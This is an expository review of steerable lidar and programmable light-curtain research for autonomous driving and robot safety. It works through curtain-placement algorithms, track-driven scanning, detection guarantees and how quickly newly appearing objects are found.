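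A dark column does not always mean the street is empty. If a pedestrian is 10 metres away and the curtain is set at 15 metres, the pedestrian blocks the laser or the camera's view, and the column stays dark. Wang and colleagues suggest using a curtain made of a few scattered lines to check the space in front.

They also proposed a curtain that follows a robot's planned path, which would be planner-driven sensing.

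### Covering as much uncertainty as possible

Ancha, Raaj and colleagues (2020), in *Active Perception using Light Curtains for Autonomous Driving*, combined a light curtain with a cheap lidar that has a single beam. The lidar's few points go to a neural network, which estimates the probability p that there is an object, such as a car, at each place on a grid of the ground. The software converts each probability into an uncertainty, using the standard formula for entropy:

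H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is highest, at 1, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.47 when p is 90% and to 0.08 when p is 99%. The formula is symmetrical, so a place with a 1% chance of containing an object also scores 0.08.

The software then looks for the curtain with the largest information gain, which is the total uncertainty before the measurement minus the expected uncertainty after it. Ancha and colleagues make two assumptions to simplify this. They treat the places on the grid as independent of one another, and they assume that a curtain removes all uncertainty from the places it covers and none from anywhere else. The gain is then the sum of the uncertainties along the curtain:

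J = Σ H(Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is the point where the curtain crosses the line of view of camera column t. Neither assumption is quite true, but they make the best curtain much easier to compute. In practice, one car can cover several neighbouring places, and a stretch of curtain hidden behind a van resolves no uncertainty.

The mirror limits which curtains are possible. If θ(Xₜ) is the mirror's setting for point Xₜ, ω its top turning speed and Δt the time between columns, then:

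|θ(Xₜ₊₁) − θ(Xₜ)| ≤ ω Δt

A curtain cannot jump from a nearby point to a distant one if the mirror would have to turn too far between two columns. Ancha and colleagues allowed 80 points per column, so even ten columns would give about 10¹⁹ combinations, too many to try one by one.

Dynamic programming avoids this by working backwards from the last column. For every point, it calculates the largest total uncertainty that a curtain could cover from there to the end, reusing the totals already calculated for the next column. The invented example below has three columns and three distances, and the mirror can move the curtain by at most one distance per column. In each cell, the first number is the uncertainty and the number in brackets is the largest total from that point on.

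| Distance | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.9 (2.0) | 0.6 (0.8) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Middle | 0.5 (2.2) | 0.1 (1.1) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| Far | 0.2 (1.9) | 0.7 (1.7) | 1.0 (1.0) |

The middle point in column 2 has an uncertainty of only 0.1, but a curtain can go from there to the far point in column 3, so the total from that point onward is 1.1. The best curtain starts in the middle and then goes far twice, for a total of 2.2. A greedy rule, which always takes the highest uncertainty within reach, would miss the most uncertain point on the grid because it would start near, stay near and finish in the middle, for a total of 1.7.

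After each curtain, the software adds the new points to those from the lidar, reruns the detector and computes the next curtain from the updated uncertainties.

### What each curtain added

Ancha and colleagues tested the method on two sets of computer-generated street scenes, because recordings from real lidars are too sparse to simulate a curtain at every possible position. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects present and makes fewer false detections. In the figures below, a detection counts as correct if the predicted box and the true one overlap by at least half of the volume the two boxes cover together.

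| Measurements | Virtual KITTI | SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|
| Single-beam lidar | 39.9 | 60.5 |
| Single-beam lidar, detector trained only on lidar | 42.4 | 60.7 |
| Plus one flat curtain at a random distance | 41.3 | 60.4 |
| Plus one flat curtain at 15 metres | 45.0 | 60.7 |
| Plus one flat curtain at the most uncertain distance | 39.4 | 60.4 |
| Plus one greedy curtain | 37.4 to 39.2 | 60.6 |
| Plus one best curtain | 58.0 | 68.8 |
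| Plus two best curtains | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| Plus three best curtains | 68.5 | 69.2 |

One well-placed curtain raised the score by 18 points on Virtual KITTI and 8 on SYNTHIA. The greedy curtain used the same kind of uncertainty map but barely raised the score, so the map helped little unless the software also planned the curtain's whole path. The second and third curtains helped a lot on Virtual KITTI but hardly at all on SYNTHIA. The SYNTHIA results are probably more reliable, because its test set has 97 scenes and the Virtual KITTI test used only one.

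Adding 10% noise to the curtain data cut the three-curtain score on Virtual KITTI from 68.5 to 60.0, though Ancha and colleagues describe the method as robust to noise. Their software was also slow, taking 0.9 seconds to compute and process one curtain and 2.6 seconds for three. A car at 50 km/h travels 36 metres in 2.6 seconds. They presented the method as one for static scenes.

The most common failure came from wrong estimates with low uncertainty. In one scene, the detector mistook a tree for a car with high probability, so the system placed the first three curtains elsewhere. The sixth touched the tree, and the detector corrected the error. In other scenes, no curtain reached the location of the error. Because entropy is equally low for probabilities near zero and near one, the rule is just as unlikely to check a place where the detector wrongly gives a pedestrian a probability near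 zero, which is a more dangerous error than braking for a tree.

### Finding the nearest obstacle in every direction

In *Active Safety Envelopes using Light Curtains with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Ancha, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used the device for a different task, finding the safety envelope, a surface that runs along the nearest obstacle in every direction. The space between the car and the envelope is free. The system can stay clear of an obstacle without recognising it, so it doesn't need a detector's probabilities.

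The system uses two kinds of curtain. For the first, a neural network forecasts where the envelope will be at the next moment, and the device places a curtain there to check. This resembles track-driven sensing because it follows surfaces that earlier curtains have found, but the system keeps no separate track for each object. The second kind is random, and the device places these curtains while the network computes its forecast. If a random curtain touches something, the software moves the forecast envelope to that point.

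To draw a random curtain, the software picks a random target distance for each column and moves the curtain as close to that distance as the mirror allows. The curtain therefore zigzags between near and far. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 10 metres away spans about 36 columns, so the curtain has several chances to cross the pedestrian's distance.

The software spreads the target distances so that the curtains cover the ground evenly by area. Since there is more ground farther out, only a quarter of the targets fall in the nearer half of the range. This is an odd choice for a safety device, because the nearest obstacles are the most urgent. But a near pedestrian spans more columns than a distant one, which partly makes up for having fewer targets nearby.

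### Calculating the chance of a hit

For a given object in a given position, Ancha and colleagues can compute exactly how likely a random curtain is to touch it. They work backwards through the columns as before, but take an average over the possible next points where the 2020 method took the maximum:

P(Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) = 1 if the curtain detects the object at Xₜ; otherwise Σ p(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) P(Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁)

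P is the chance of a detection from column t to the last column, and p is the chance that the curtain goes to a particular next point. The calculation tracks two points at a time because the mirror also has a maximum acceleration, which limits how sharply the curtain can bend.

The three-column grid shows how this works if we ignore the acceleration limit. Suppose an object fills the far point in columns 2 and 3. The curtain starts at a random point in column 1 and moves to a random reachable point in each later column, with all options equally likely. From the near, middle and far points in column 2, the chances of hitting the object are 0, 1/3 and 1. From the same points in column 1, they are 1/6, 4/9 and 2/3, so the overall chance of a hit is their average, about 43%.

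If one curtain has a chance p of detecting the object, then n independent curtains have this chance of detecting it at least once:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Four curtains would have an 89% chance of finding the object in the example. For real road users, Ancha and colleagues used the average dimensions of each class of object in KITTI, a set of recordings from real streets. They calculated that four random curtains, which take 67 milliseconds, would have at least a 90% chance of detecting an object of any class. This implies that a single curtain has at least a 44% chance of detecting an object of the hardest class.

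The 67-millisecond figure applies only if the device places random curtains and nothing else. In the complete system, the device placed two random curtains in each 75-millisecond cycle and used the rest of the time for the forecast. The table shows how long each arrangement would take to reach 90%.

| Chance per curtain | Chance after four curtains | Curtains needed for 90% | Time with random curtains only | Time in the complete system |
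|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 90% | 4 | 67 ms | 150 ms |
| 20% | 59% | 11 | 183 ms | 450 ms |
| 10% | 34% | 22 | 367 ms | 825 ms |

A car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 11.5 metres in 825. The difference matters for small obstacles. The 90% figure may not apply to small children, who are smaller than the average KITTI pedestrian.

The guarantee also depends on the calculation's assumptions. Someone has to specify the object's shape and position, and the object has to be in plain view and stay nearly still while the device places the curtains. A simulator has to predict correctly how bright the object will appear, because the software ignores anything below a set threshold. If a pedestrian's coat is too dark to reach that threshold, p is zero and extra curtains don't help. If p is an average across pedestrians, the formula can overstate the chance of detection. Suppose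 each curtain has an 88% chance of detecting any given pedestrian in one half of the population and no chance of detecting anyone in the other half. The average is 44%, but the chance of detecting a random pedestrian can't exceed 50%, however many curtains the device places.

Within those limits, the guarantee lets an engineer choose the smallest object that matters, calculate how long the device needs to find it, and limit the car's speed accordingly. AEye's background scan, whose density is unstated, does not allow this.

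Ancha and colleagues also measured how much the random curtains helped in simulated city traffic.

| Curtains | Typical error in distance | Distances within a factor of 1.25 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and random | 1.46 m | 74% |
| Forecast only | 2.03 m | 68% |
| Random only | 2.27 m | 61% |

In one scene with three pedestrians, the forecast missed two of them. The first random curtain found one and the second found the other. The table does not show how often this happens, because it averages over all directions, most of which contain no pedestrian. The network also started each run with the correct envelope, so it did not have to discover the objects present at the start.

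### An object that nobody suspected

The 2020 rule improves the system's estimates of things it has some reason to consider, while the random curtains in the 2021 system limit how long an object can go undetected when the system has no reason to consider it.

Suppose the single lidar beam passes over the head of a child standing between two parked cars. The detector has no points there and gives the place a 1% chance of containing a pedestrian, while it gives a nearby bush 50%. The 2020 rule scores the uncertainty at the bush as 1 and at the child's position as 0.08, so a curtain would have to cross more than 12 places like the child's to match the bush. A random curtain's chance of touching the child doesn't depend on the detector's estimate.

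The 2020 rule would send curtains to unmeasured places first if its internal map gave each of them a 50% probability of containing an object, because uncertainty is highest at 50%. Its blind spot comes from its detector, which treats a lack of points as evidence that nothing is there. *CARE* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in an uncertainty-based lidar rule, which had the best overall recall in the paper's tests but detected fewer objects at first sighting than a camera-guided rule.

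Random curtains also have a drawback, because most of them touch nothing useful. In *Active Velocity Estimation using Light Curtains via Self-Supervised Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ancha, Pathak and colleagues (2023) used the device to estimate how objects move. Their software switched between four rules for placing curtains, one that checked predicted positions and three that targeted different kinds of uncertainty, and filled idle time with random curtains. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it forecast which places would be occupied, counting both false alarms and misses. In a test with two real pedestrians, random curtains alone scored 0.24, the lowest result. The rule that targeted uncertainty about objects' positions scored 0.33, and switching between the rules scored 0.37. Estimating a pedestrian's speed requires measuring the same person repeatedly, which random curtains seldom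 do.

But that test could not penalise a method for missing someone completely. Ancha and colleagues had no separate record of where the pedestrians were, so they compared each forecast with what the light curtain measured next. The software used the same comparison to decide which of the four rules was working best, so it would not have lowered its rating of a rule for missing a pedestrian whom no curtain touched.

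### From cars to factory robots

Much of the original case for light curtains on cars was their price. In 2020 a laboratory prototype cost about $1,000, while the 64-beam lidar common in research cost more than $80,000. Solid-state lidars have since become cheaper than that prototype. The curtain's range, about 20 metres in daylight, is also short for a car. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 46 km/h or less.

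In *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains*, Ram, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) used the device in a setting that suits it better. They mounted two on a ceiling above four robot arms and wrapped a curtain closely around the arms as they moved. The robot stopped if anything touched the curtain for more than four frames in a row, a delay of about a tenth of a second that filtered out interference from other sensors. The arms' joint positions determined where the curtain went, so the system needed no forecast, detector or estimate of uncertainty. A worker's hand would trigger it even if no one had expected a hand there. A car cannot copy this directly, because it needs to detect obstacles many metres before they reach it.

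Researchers have continued to use uncertainty to steer other sensors. *Adaptive Motorized LiDAR Scanning Control for Robust Localization with OpenStreetMap* (2025) describes a motorized lidar that turns towards the views most useful for working out the robot's own position. It weighs the uncertainty in the robot's estimated movement against how much the map can contribute in each direction, and neither measure is designed to reveal an unexpected pedestrian.

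*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes the aim of active perception as resolving the uncertainty that hinders a pending decision. The 2020 light-curtain rule, by contrast, gave an uncertain object on a lawn the same weight as one in the car's lane, although only the second was likely to affect the driving. Weighting by the decision would correct that, but it would not help with the child between the parked cars, because a place that scores 0.08 would still score low unless the system gave it a very large weight.

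Li and colleagues argue that an active system should be able to report which information was missing when it made a decision. A light curtain makes part of this easy, because each curtain's command is a list of the points it will cover. If the car stored those lists, an investigator could see whether any curtain was supposed to pass through the spot where the child stood.

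## Michigan: scanning where objects were last seen

The random light curtains gave every place within range some chance of being measured, regardless of what the software predicted would be there. A University of Michigan system relies much more on prediction, using the objects detected in recent frames to predict where objects will be in the next one. The lidar then scans those regions densely and takes only a sparse random sample of everything else. This sensing is track-driven and does not use the vehicle's planned path.

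Scanning where objects were last seen is meant to save power. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (Shoouri, Tavakoli Taba and Kim, 2026) puts a car camera's consumption at 1 to 5 watts and a lidar's at 10 to 100, since a lidar must produce its own light. A conventional lidar repeats the same full scan 10 or 20 times a second, although most of the street has barely changed between scans.

### From past detections to a scan pattern

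The system builds on CMT, a neural network that Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Cross Modal Transformer*. CMT detects objects by combining lidar points with images from several cameras. It has 900 "queries", each a list of numbers that can come to represent one object. The Michigan system stores the queries from the last four frames, along with each object's estimated position and velocity. Before the next scan, it goes through these steps:

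1. It moves each stored object to where it should be one frame later. If C is the object's centre, V its velocity, Δt the time between frames and R the sensor's rotation in that time, the new centre is C′ = (C + V Δt) Rᵀ.
2. It compares these positions with the objects in the following stored frame, and links objects of the same type that are close together.
3. A small network combines the linked queries, frame by frame, into predicted queries for the coming frame.
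4. A second network, the mask generator, divides the lidar's view into blocks and uses the predicted queries to choose a dense or a sparse scan for each one.

The linked queries serve as tracks, although the system keeps no separate list of tracks. Every beam fires in a dense block, while each beam in a sparse block fires at random with a preset probability, such as 6.25% or 12.5%. This sparse firing is the system's background scan. If all the sparse blocks used 6.25% and the lidar skipped 66% of its measurements overall, dense blocks would make up about 30% of the view.

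### Training the mask

Training adjusts the networks to reduce a weighted sum of four penalties:

- errors in the final detections
- differences between the predicted queries and those that CMT produces from a full scan
- differences between the dense blocks and the labelled positions of the objects
- the worst of those block errors for small objects, such as pedestrians.

The last penalty uses a measure from finance called conditional value at risk. If N is the number of errors, ℓₖ the size of each one, β the share that counts as "worst" and m the error that only this share exceeds, the penalty is:

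m + (1 / βN) Σ max(ℓₖ − m, 0)

Suppose there are ten errors, β is 20%, and the three largest errors are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Then m is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5 + (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.8, which is the average of the two largest errors. When a network is trained with this penalty, covering many pedestrians well can't make up for covering one badly.

Neural networks learn through small corrections, which are hard to calculate when the only options are dense and sparse scanning. Shoouri and colleagues used a standard technique called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores for the two options and picks the option with the higher score, but calculates the corrections from a smooth version of that choice. CMT also sorts lidar points into small boxes, which normally stops corrections from reaching the mask generator, so the Michigan software passes each box's correction to the points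 nearest its centre.

The training labels include objects that have only just appeared, so the network is penalized for scanning a new pedestrian sparsely, even though none of its stored frames contained that pedestrian. It may therefore learn to scan places where new objects often turn up, such as the road next to a tracked car. Gong and colleagues, however, write that in scanners of this kind every dense region traces back to an object the system has already seen. Shoouri and colleagues report no test of how far their network departs from that description.

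### A third of the measurements, similar accuracy

The Michigan group ran its main tests on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The recording cars had a 32-beam lidar and six cameras, and people labelled the objects in two frames per second (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). The group also used a Lyft dataset with a 64-beam lidar and five labelled frames per second. The researchers worked from recorded scans rather than testing a real steerable lidar, and they assumed that such a lidar could switch any beam on or off.

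The baseline was CMT with a full scan. Scores are mean average precision, as in the 2020 light-curtain tests. In nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the object's true centre, and the score averages over four such distances, from half a metre to four metres, and ten types of object.

| Test | Full scan | Steered scan | Measurements skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
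| nuScenes validation, small images | 67.9 | 67.5 | 66.0% |
| nuScenes validation, large images | 70.3 | 71.0 | 66.8% |
| nuScenes test set, small images | 68.6 | 68.3 | 63.8% |
| nuScenes test set, large images | 70.4 | 70.0 | 64.2% |
| Lyft validation | 48.4 | 48.4 | 68.7% |

Steering the scan reduced accuracy very little. With large images, it scored higher than the full scan on the validation data but not on the test set, so it is safer to call the two equal. The scores also compare well with those of other detectors that use full scans, such as BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, which scored 68.5 and 69.9 on the nuScenes validation data.

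In these tests, the four stored frames came from full scans, so a miss caused by a sparse scan could not carry over into the next prediction. A car using the system would not have those full scans, so Shoouri and colleagues ran a second test in which only the first four frames of each sequence were full scans. The nuScenes scores stayed at 67.5 and 71.0, with 65.3% and 66.4% of measurements skipped, and the Lyft score was 48.6, with 67.2% skipped. Errors evidently did not build up enough to lower the average scores.

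The tables compare the steered scan only with full scans, so they don't show how much the aiming helped. A network with six cameras might have done nearly as well with any third of the lidar data. Comparing the steered scan with one of the same size, spread evenly over the view, would have settled this.

The paper's main claim is that the system cuts lidar energy by more than 65%, but the researchers measured the share of measurements skipped, which was slightly below 65% on the nuScenes test set. That share equals the energy saved only if all of a lidar's power goes into measuring. The 32-beam lidar in nuScenes uses about 12 watts, and some of that runs the motor and electronics. If the laser used half the power, skipping 66% of the shots would save 4 watts, or a third of the total. The extra networks would not reduce this saving, because CMT has fewer points to process and the total computation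 fell by 2% to 4%.

Shoouri and colleagues report that storing four frames instead of two raised the nuScenes score from 66.7 to 67.5, and suggest that a longer history helps with objects that are farther away or re-enter the scene. They give no separate scores for distant or re-entering objects, and they did not test newly appearing objects separately.

### How long a new object might wait

A simple calculation shows what could happen to an object outside the dense blocks. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the Michigan tests. Suppose an untracked object covers 20 of the lidar's scan directions, the background scan measures each direction with a probability of 5% per frame, and the detector needs three returns in the same frame. If n is the number of directions, p the probability of measuring each and r the number of returns needed, the chance of detection per frame is:

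q = 1 − Σ (from k = 0 to r − 1) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This gives a q of about 7.5%, so detecting the object takes an average of 1/q, or about 13 frames. At ten frames a second that is 1.3 seconds, in which a car moving at 15 metres a second travels about 20 metres. A full scan would return 20 points from the same object and detect it in the first frame.

The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

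| Case | Chance per frame | Average wait | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 directions, 5% background scan, three returns | 7.5% | 1.3 s | 20 m |
| Background scan of 2.5% | 1.3% | 7.7 s | 116 m |
| Background scan of 6.25% | 13% | 0.8 s | 12 m |
| Background scan of 12.5% | 46% | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Object covers 10 directions | 1.2% | 8.7 s | 130 m |
| Object covers 40 directions | 32% | 0.3 s | 5 m |
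| Two returns needed | 26% | 0.4 s | 6 m |
| Four returns needed | 1.6% | 6.3 s | 94 m |

Halving the background scan makes the average wait almost six times as long, because the detector needs several shots that happen to hit the object in the same frame. Between the two sparse settings that Shoouri and colleagues give as examples, 6.25% and 12.5%, the average wait differs by a factor of almost four.

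The calculation also shows how such a loop can keep missing the same object. While the object has no track, the lidar gets an average of one return from it per frame, too few for a detection. An undetected object does not enter the internal map, so the system does not scan its position densely, and the next frame again brings about one return. Once a single frame happens to bring enough returns for a detection, the system scans the object densely, gets 20 returns and detects it easily from then on.

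False alarms don't last in the same way. If the system mistakes a shadow or a bush for a pedestrian, it scans that spot densely in the next frame, and the extra points will probably correct the error. The loop therefore corrects false alarms faster than missed objects, though the reverse would be safer. It can also lose track of an object it has already detected. Four stored frames cover two seconds of labelled nuScenes data but only 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second. At that rate, the system would probably treat a cyclist hidden behind a van for more than 0.4 seconds as a new object.

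### What the calculation assumes

Waits vary widely around the average. In the starting case, half of all objects are detected within nine frames, but one in ten is still undetected after 29, when the car has travelled 44 metres. Real waits can vary even more, since some objects are harder to detect in every frame. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, tested ordinary video detectors, with no steering, and found a roughly similar distribution but with more very long waits. One detector took more than 100 frames to find 10.2% of the objects, where the formula predicted 5.3%. The slowest cases included blurred and partly hidden objects.

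Three returns may be too few to detect an object. In *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022), Richter, Faion and colleagues at Bosch recorded the same streets with two types of lidar. Their detectors needed an average of 62 to 98 points per object to find half of them. Newer networks may need fewer, but a detector like Bosch's would often miss a 20-point object even with a full scan.

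The calculation also assumes that the object's apparent size stays constant, which is reasonable for a cyclist riding alongside but too pessimistic for one the car is approaching. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, calculated that 10 beams of an 80-beam roadside lidar cross a car at 80 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 43 at 20 metres. The number of scan directions across the object's width grows in the same way, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the total number that cover it. If the object in the starting case first appears 60 metres ahead and the car closes in at 15 metres a second, the average wait falls from 13 frames to about seven, during which the car travels 11 metres. But small road users return fewer points than cars at the same distance. In Cui and colleagues' measurements, a bicycle 20 metres away returned about as many points as a car at 40.

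Another assumption is that the lidar draws a new random pattern for every frame, independently of the last, as the Michigan system does in its sparse blocks. A fixed pattern could do much worse. *Which LiDAR scanning pattern is better for roadside perception* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repetitive lidars, which measure the same directions in every cycle, from non-repetitive ones, which fill in the gaps over time. If the lidar drew its 5% pattern once and kept it, there would be a 92.5% chance that fewer than three of the chosen directions hit the object, and repeating the scan would not help until the object moved across the view or appeared larger. An object on a collision course, like the deer in the highway example, stays at the same angle from the car, so a pattern that missed it would keep missing it until it was close enough to cover more directions.

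A fixed pattern is better when the detector needs only one return. A regular grid that measures every twentieth direction then hits the object in every frame, while the random pattern hits it in 64% of them.

### Adding up scans and using cameras

The starting case treats each frame separately, but many detectors combine several scans. On nuScenes, CMT follows the usual practice of adding the points from the nine previous scans to the current one. If the detector can combine returns this way, the third return arrives after an average of 3.5 frames instead of 13, and the car travels only 5 metres in that time. This works best for slow objects. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 centimetres between frames, so the returns stay close together. A motorcycle at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres, and the system can't correct for that movement until it has a track for the motorcycle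 and therefore knows its speed.

Cameras can also shorten the wait, because they record the whole scene however sparse the lidar scan is. Suppose the cameras alone have a 30% chance of detecting the object in each frame, independently of the lidar. The combined chance is then 1 − 0.925 × 0.7, or about 35%, and the average wait falls to less than three frames. In the dark, the cameras' chance might be only 5%, making the average wait about eight frames. In the Michigan system, a camera detection also breaks the loop, because it adds the object to the stored history and the lidar can scan it densely in the next frame.

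How well cameras can fill in for lidar depends on training. Yan and colleagues trained one version of CMT with some examples that contained only camera images or only lidar points. It scored 70.3 with both sensors and 38.3 with cameras alone. A version trained only on complete data scored zero without lidar. Cameras can therefore detect many, but far from all, of the objects that the lidar barely scans, and only if the network was trained to work without lidar.

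Selective processing can run into the same loop, but *CaTDet* (Mao, Kong and Dally, 2018) kept the delay short. It used tracks to choose which parts of a camera image a large network should examine, while a smaller, less accurate network searched every full image for new objects. On recordings from German streets, this cut the number of calculations by a factor of five to nine with no loss of average precision, and detection took only 0.3 frames longer. However, a lidar that skips two thirds of its measurements has no complete scan for a second network to search.

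### Why the average can stay high

Long delays for new objects may not show up in average accuracy, because most of the objects in any frame already have tracks. NuScenes frames contain 20 vehicles and seven pedestrians on average. In the validation data, Gong and colleagues counted 4,148 first sightings in 6,019 labelled frames, or about 0.7 per frame. These figures suggest that roughly one object in 40 is new. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since they counted only objects within 50 metres.

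Suppose a full scan detects 80% of the objects in each frame. If a steered scan detects 80% of the tracked objects and none of the new ones, its recall is still 78%. If the denser scanning also raises recall for tracked objects to 82%, overall recall returns to 80%, even though the system misses every object when it first appears. Mao, Yang and Dally showed the same effect with a real video detector. When they deleted its first five detections of every object, its mean average precision fell only from 64 to 63, but their measure of average delay rose from 9 frames to almost 14.

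An average score can also hide differences between types of object. On the Lyft data, the Michigan system matched the full scan's overall score of 48.4, but its score for motorcycles fell from 31.4 to 23.0. Scores for trucks and buses also fell. Scores rose from 21.1 to 29.3 for bicycles and from 20.5 to 25.2 for pedestrians, possibly because of the extra training on small objects.

Still, the steady averages limit how bad the delays can have been. If every new object had gone undetected for three labelled frames, or a second and a half, about 8% of all objects would have been affected at any time, and the scores would probably have dropped by several points. The results fit better with short delays for most new objects and long ones for a few, or with a miss of a single labelled frame, which in nuScenes is half a second, or 7.5 metres at 15 metres a second. Gong and colleagues later scored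 first sightings separately, using a simplified version of the Michigan method, and found that this version detected fewer of them than a full scan.

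## Tokyo: measuring what track-driven scanning misses

Average scores are a poor measure of how well a system detects newly appearing objects, so in August 2026 Gong and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Informatics, published a test that scores first sightings separately. They found that a track-driven lidar using 35% of its scan directions kept 93% of a full scan's overall recall, but only 70% of its first-sighting recall. They also tested a remedy called CARE, which reserves some measurements for objects that a camera has detected but that aren't yet being tracked.

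### Scoring an object's first frame

The test uses the 150 validation scenes in nuScenes, where the labelled frames are half a second apart. A first sighting is the first labelled frame in which an object appears within 50 metres of the car. Objects present at the start of a scene don't count, nor do those that reappear after a gap in their labels. This leaves 4,148 first sightings of cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. First-sighting recall is the share of these that the lidar detector finds in that same frame, with the right type and a centre within two metres of the true one.

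Gong and colleagues divide the lidar's view into 512 columns and 32 rows, or 16,384 scan directions. A scanning policy can use 10%, 20% or 35% of them, which is about 1,640, 3,280 or 5,730 directions. The largest budget roughly matches the one Shoouri and colleagues used in Michigan.

The policy must choose its directions before it receives any lidar data from the frame. Software then deletes the recorded points in all other directions and passes the rest to CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector. If a policy received the points first, it could keep just the ones on objects, which no real scanner can do.

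The track-driven policy, a simplified version of Michigan's, predicts where each tracked object will be in the next labelled frame and uses up to 70% of the budget on the directions that cover it. The objects take turns receiving one direction each, starting with the nearest, so a bus beside the car can't use up the whole 70%. The rest of the budget goes to a background scan in random directions.

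The test only emulated a steered lidar, and it may exaggerate the problem because it keeps the chosen directions the same for half a second, or about ten scans of the nuScenes lidar. A background scan that misses a new object will probably keep missing it for that long. A real steered lidar could draw a new random pattern for every scan.

### Reserving measurements for objects without tracks

CARE spends the first 70% of the budget in the same way, but it uses the cameras to decide where the other 30% should go:

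1. An image detector called YOLOX draws a box around each object it finds in the camera images.
2. The software projects the forecast centre of each tracked object into the images. If the centre falls inside a box of the same type, the tracks "explain" that detection.
3. The software converts each unexplained box into a wedge of lidar directions. The box gives no distance, so the wedge has no depth.
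4. The lidar measures the wedges, and any budget left over goes to the random background scan.

A pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall who steps out 20 metres away covers about two columns and four rows. If CARE adds its margin of two columns and one row on every side, the wedge contains 36 directions. At the 10% budget, the reserve has about 490 directions, enough for 13 such pedestrians but fewer than four cars seen from the side at the same distance.

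The reserve therefore fills up quickly. At the 10% budget, unexplained detections alone filled it in 79% of frames. The background scan comes last, so it gets no measurements when the reserve is full. An untracked object that the camera also missed, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, would then get no lidar measurements unless it was next to something the lidar was scanning. Setting aside a small fixed share for the background scan would prevent this but would leave fewer camera-guided measurements.

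CARE can also wrongly match a new object to an existing track. If a child steps out 10 metres away, directly in front of a tracked pedestrian 40 metres away, the forecast for the distant pedestrian may fall inside the child's box, and CARE would then treat the child as already tracked. Such errors affected 32.5% of the new objects that the camera detected. They made little difference in the tests, where reserving measurements for these objects as well led to only four more detections at the 10% budget. CenterPoint missed 85% of these objects even when the lidar scanned their directions.

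False camera detections do less harm, since they can use up the reserve but can't take measurements from tracked objects.

CARE uses tracks and camera detections to decide where the lidar measures, regardless of the vehicle's planned path. A pedestrian who appears behind the vehicle as it drives away gets the same priority as one who steps into its lane.

### How much the reserve recovered

The table shows how recall changed, in percentage points, when CARE replaced the plain track-driven policy.

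| Budget | First-sighting recall | 95% confidence interval | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.2 | 4.3 to 6.2 | −0.8 |
| 20% | +5.2 | 4.3 to 6.2 | −0.5 |
| 35% | +4.3 | 3.5 to 5.1 | +0.6 |

A gain of 5.2 points means CARE detected about 216 more of the 4,148 objects in the first frame where each appeared. Gong and colleagues had set a target gain of five points before the tests, and CARE reached it at the two smaller budgets. At those budgets it also lost a little overall recall, because the measurements it used for new objects were unavailable for the rest of the scene.

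Even a full scan had a first-sighting recall of only 0.245 and an overall recall of 0.494. It detected about 1,020 of the new objects in their first frame, compared with about 890 for CARE at the 35% budget (88% of the full scan's first-sighting recall) and 710 for the track-driven policy (70%). CARE therefore recovered about 60% of the first sightings that the track-driven policy lost by scanning fewer directions.

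The ceiling is low partly because the nuScenes annotators labelled an object as soon as a single lidar or radar point fell on it, as Caesar and colleagues explain. Many objects therefore have too few points for a detector to recognise them when they are first labelled. The ceiling also depends on the detector. Gong and colleagues used only one pair, CenterPoint for lidar and YOLOX for images. A better lidar detector might narrow or widen the gap between the policies.

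At the 10% budget, CARE cut the average time to first detection by about 0.12 labelled frames, or 60 milliseconds, in which a car at 15 metres a second travels 0.9 metres. Most objects gained nothing. If the whole improvement came from the extra 5.2% of objects detected in their first frame, the lidar found those objects more than a second earlier on average, or 17 metres of driving. These times come from a single run of the test and count any object still undetected after three seconds as taking three seconds.

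In a test on a quarter of the scenes, CARE still raised first-sighting recall by 4.6, 5.3 and 2.6 points when its camera detections were half a second old.

### Better forecasts do not find new objects

Gong and colleagues tested whether a better tracker could replace a camera reserve. They substituted the object's true next position, which no real tracker could know, for every forecast. Overall recall rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points, but first-sighting recall changed by at most 0.5 points, which could have been chance. A perfect forecast of a van's position does not reveal the cyclist about to appear from behind it. CARE with ordinary forecasts detected 3.7 to 4.7 points more of the new objects than the policy with perfect forecasts.

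This rules out poor forecasting as the main cause of the missed first sightings. It doesn't show whether the simplified track-driven policy is a fair substitute for the Michigan system. Unlike the substitute, the Michigan system can detect new objects with its cameras and may have learned where they tend to appear.

Gong and colleagues argue that their substitute does not understate such methods, partly because a policy they trained on 20 separate scenes to score scan directions failed to beat CARE. But that policy matched CARE on first sightings, four or five points above the track-driven policy. They don't list its inputs, so it is hard to tell whether it learned where new objects appear or relied on the camera. Either way, its result means the real Michigan system might do better than the substitute.

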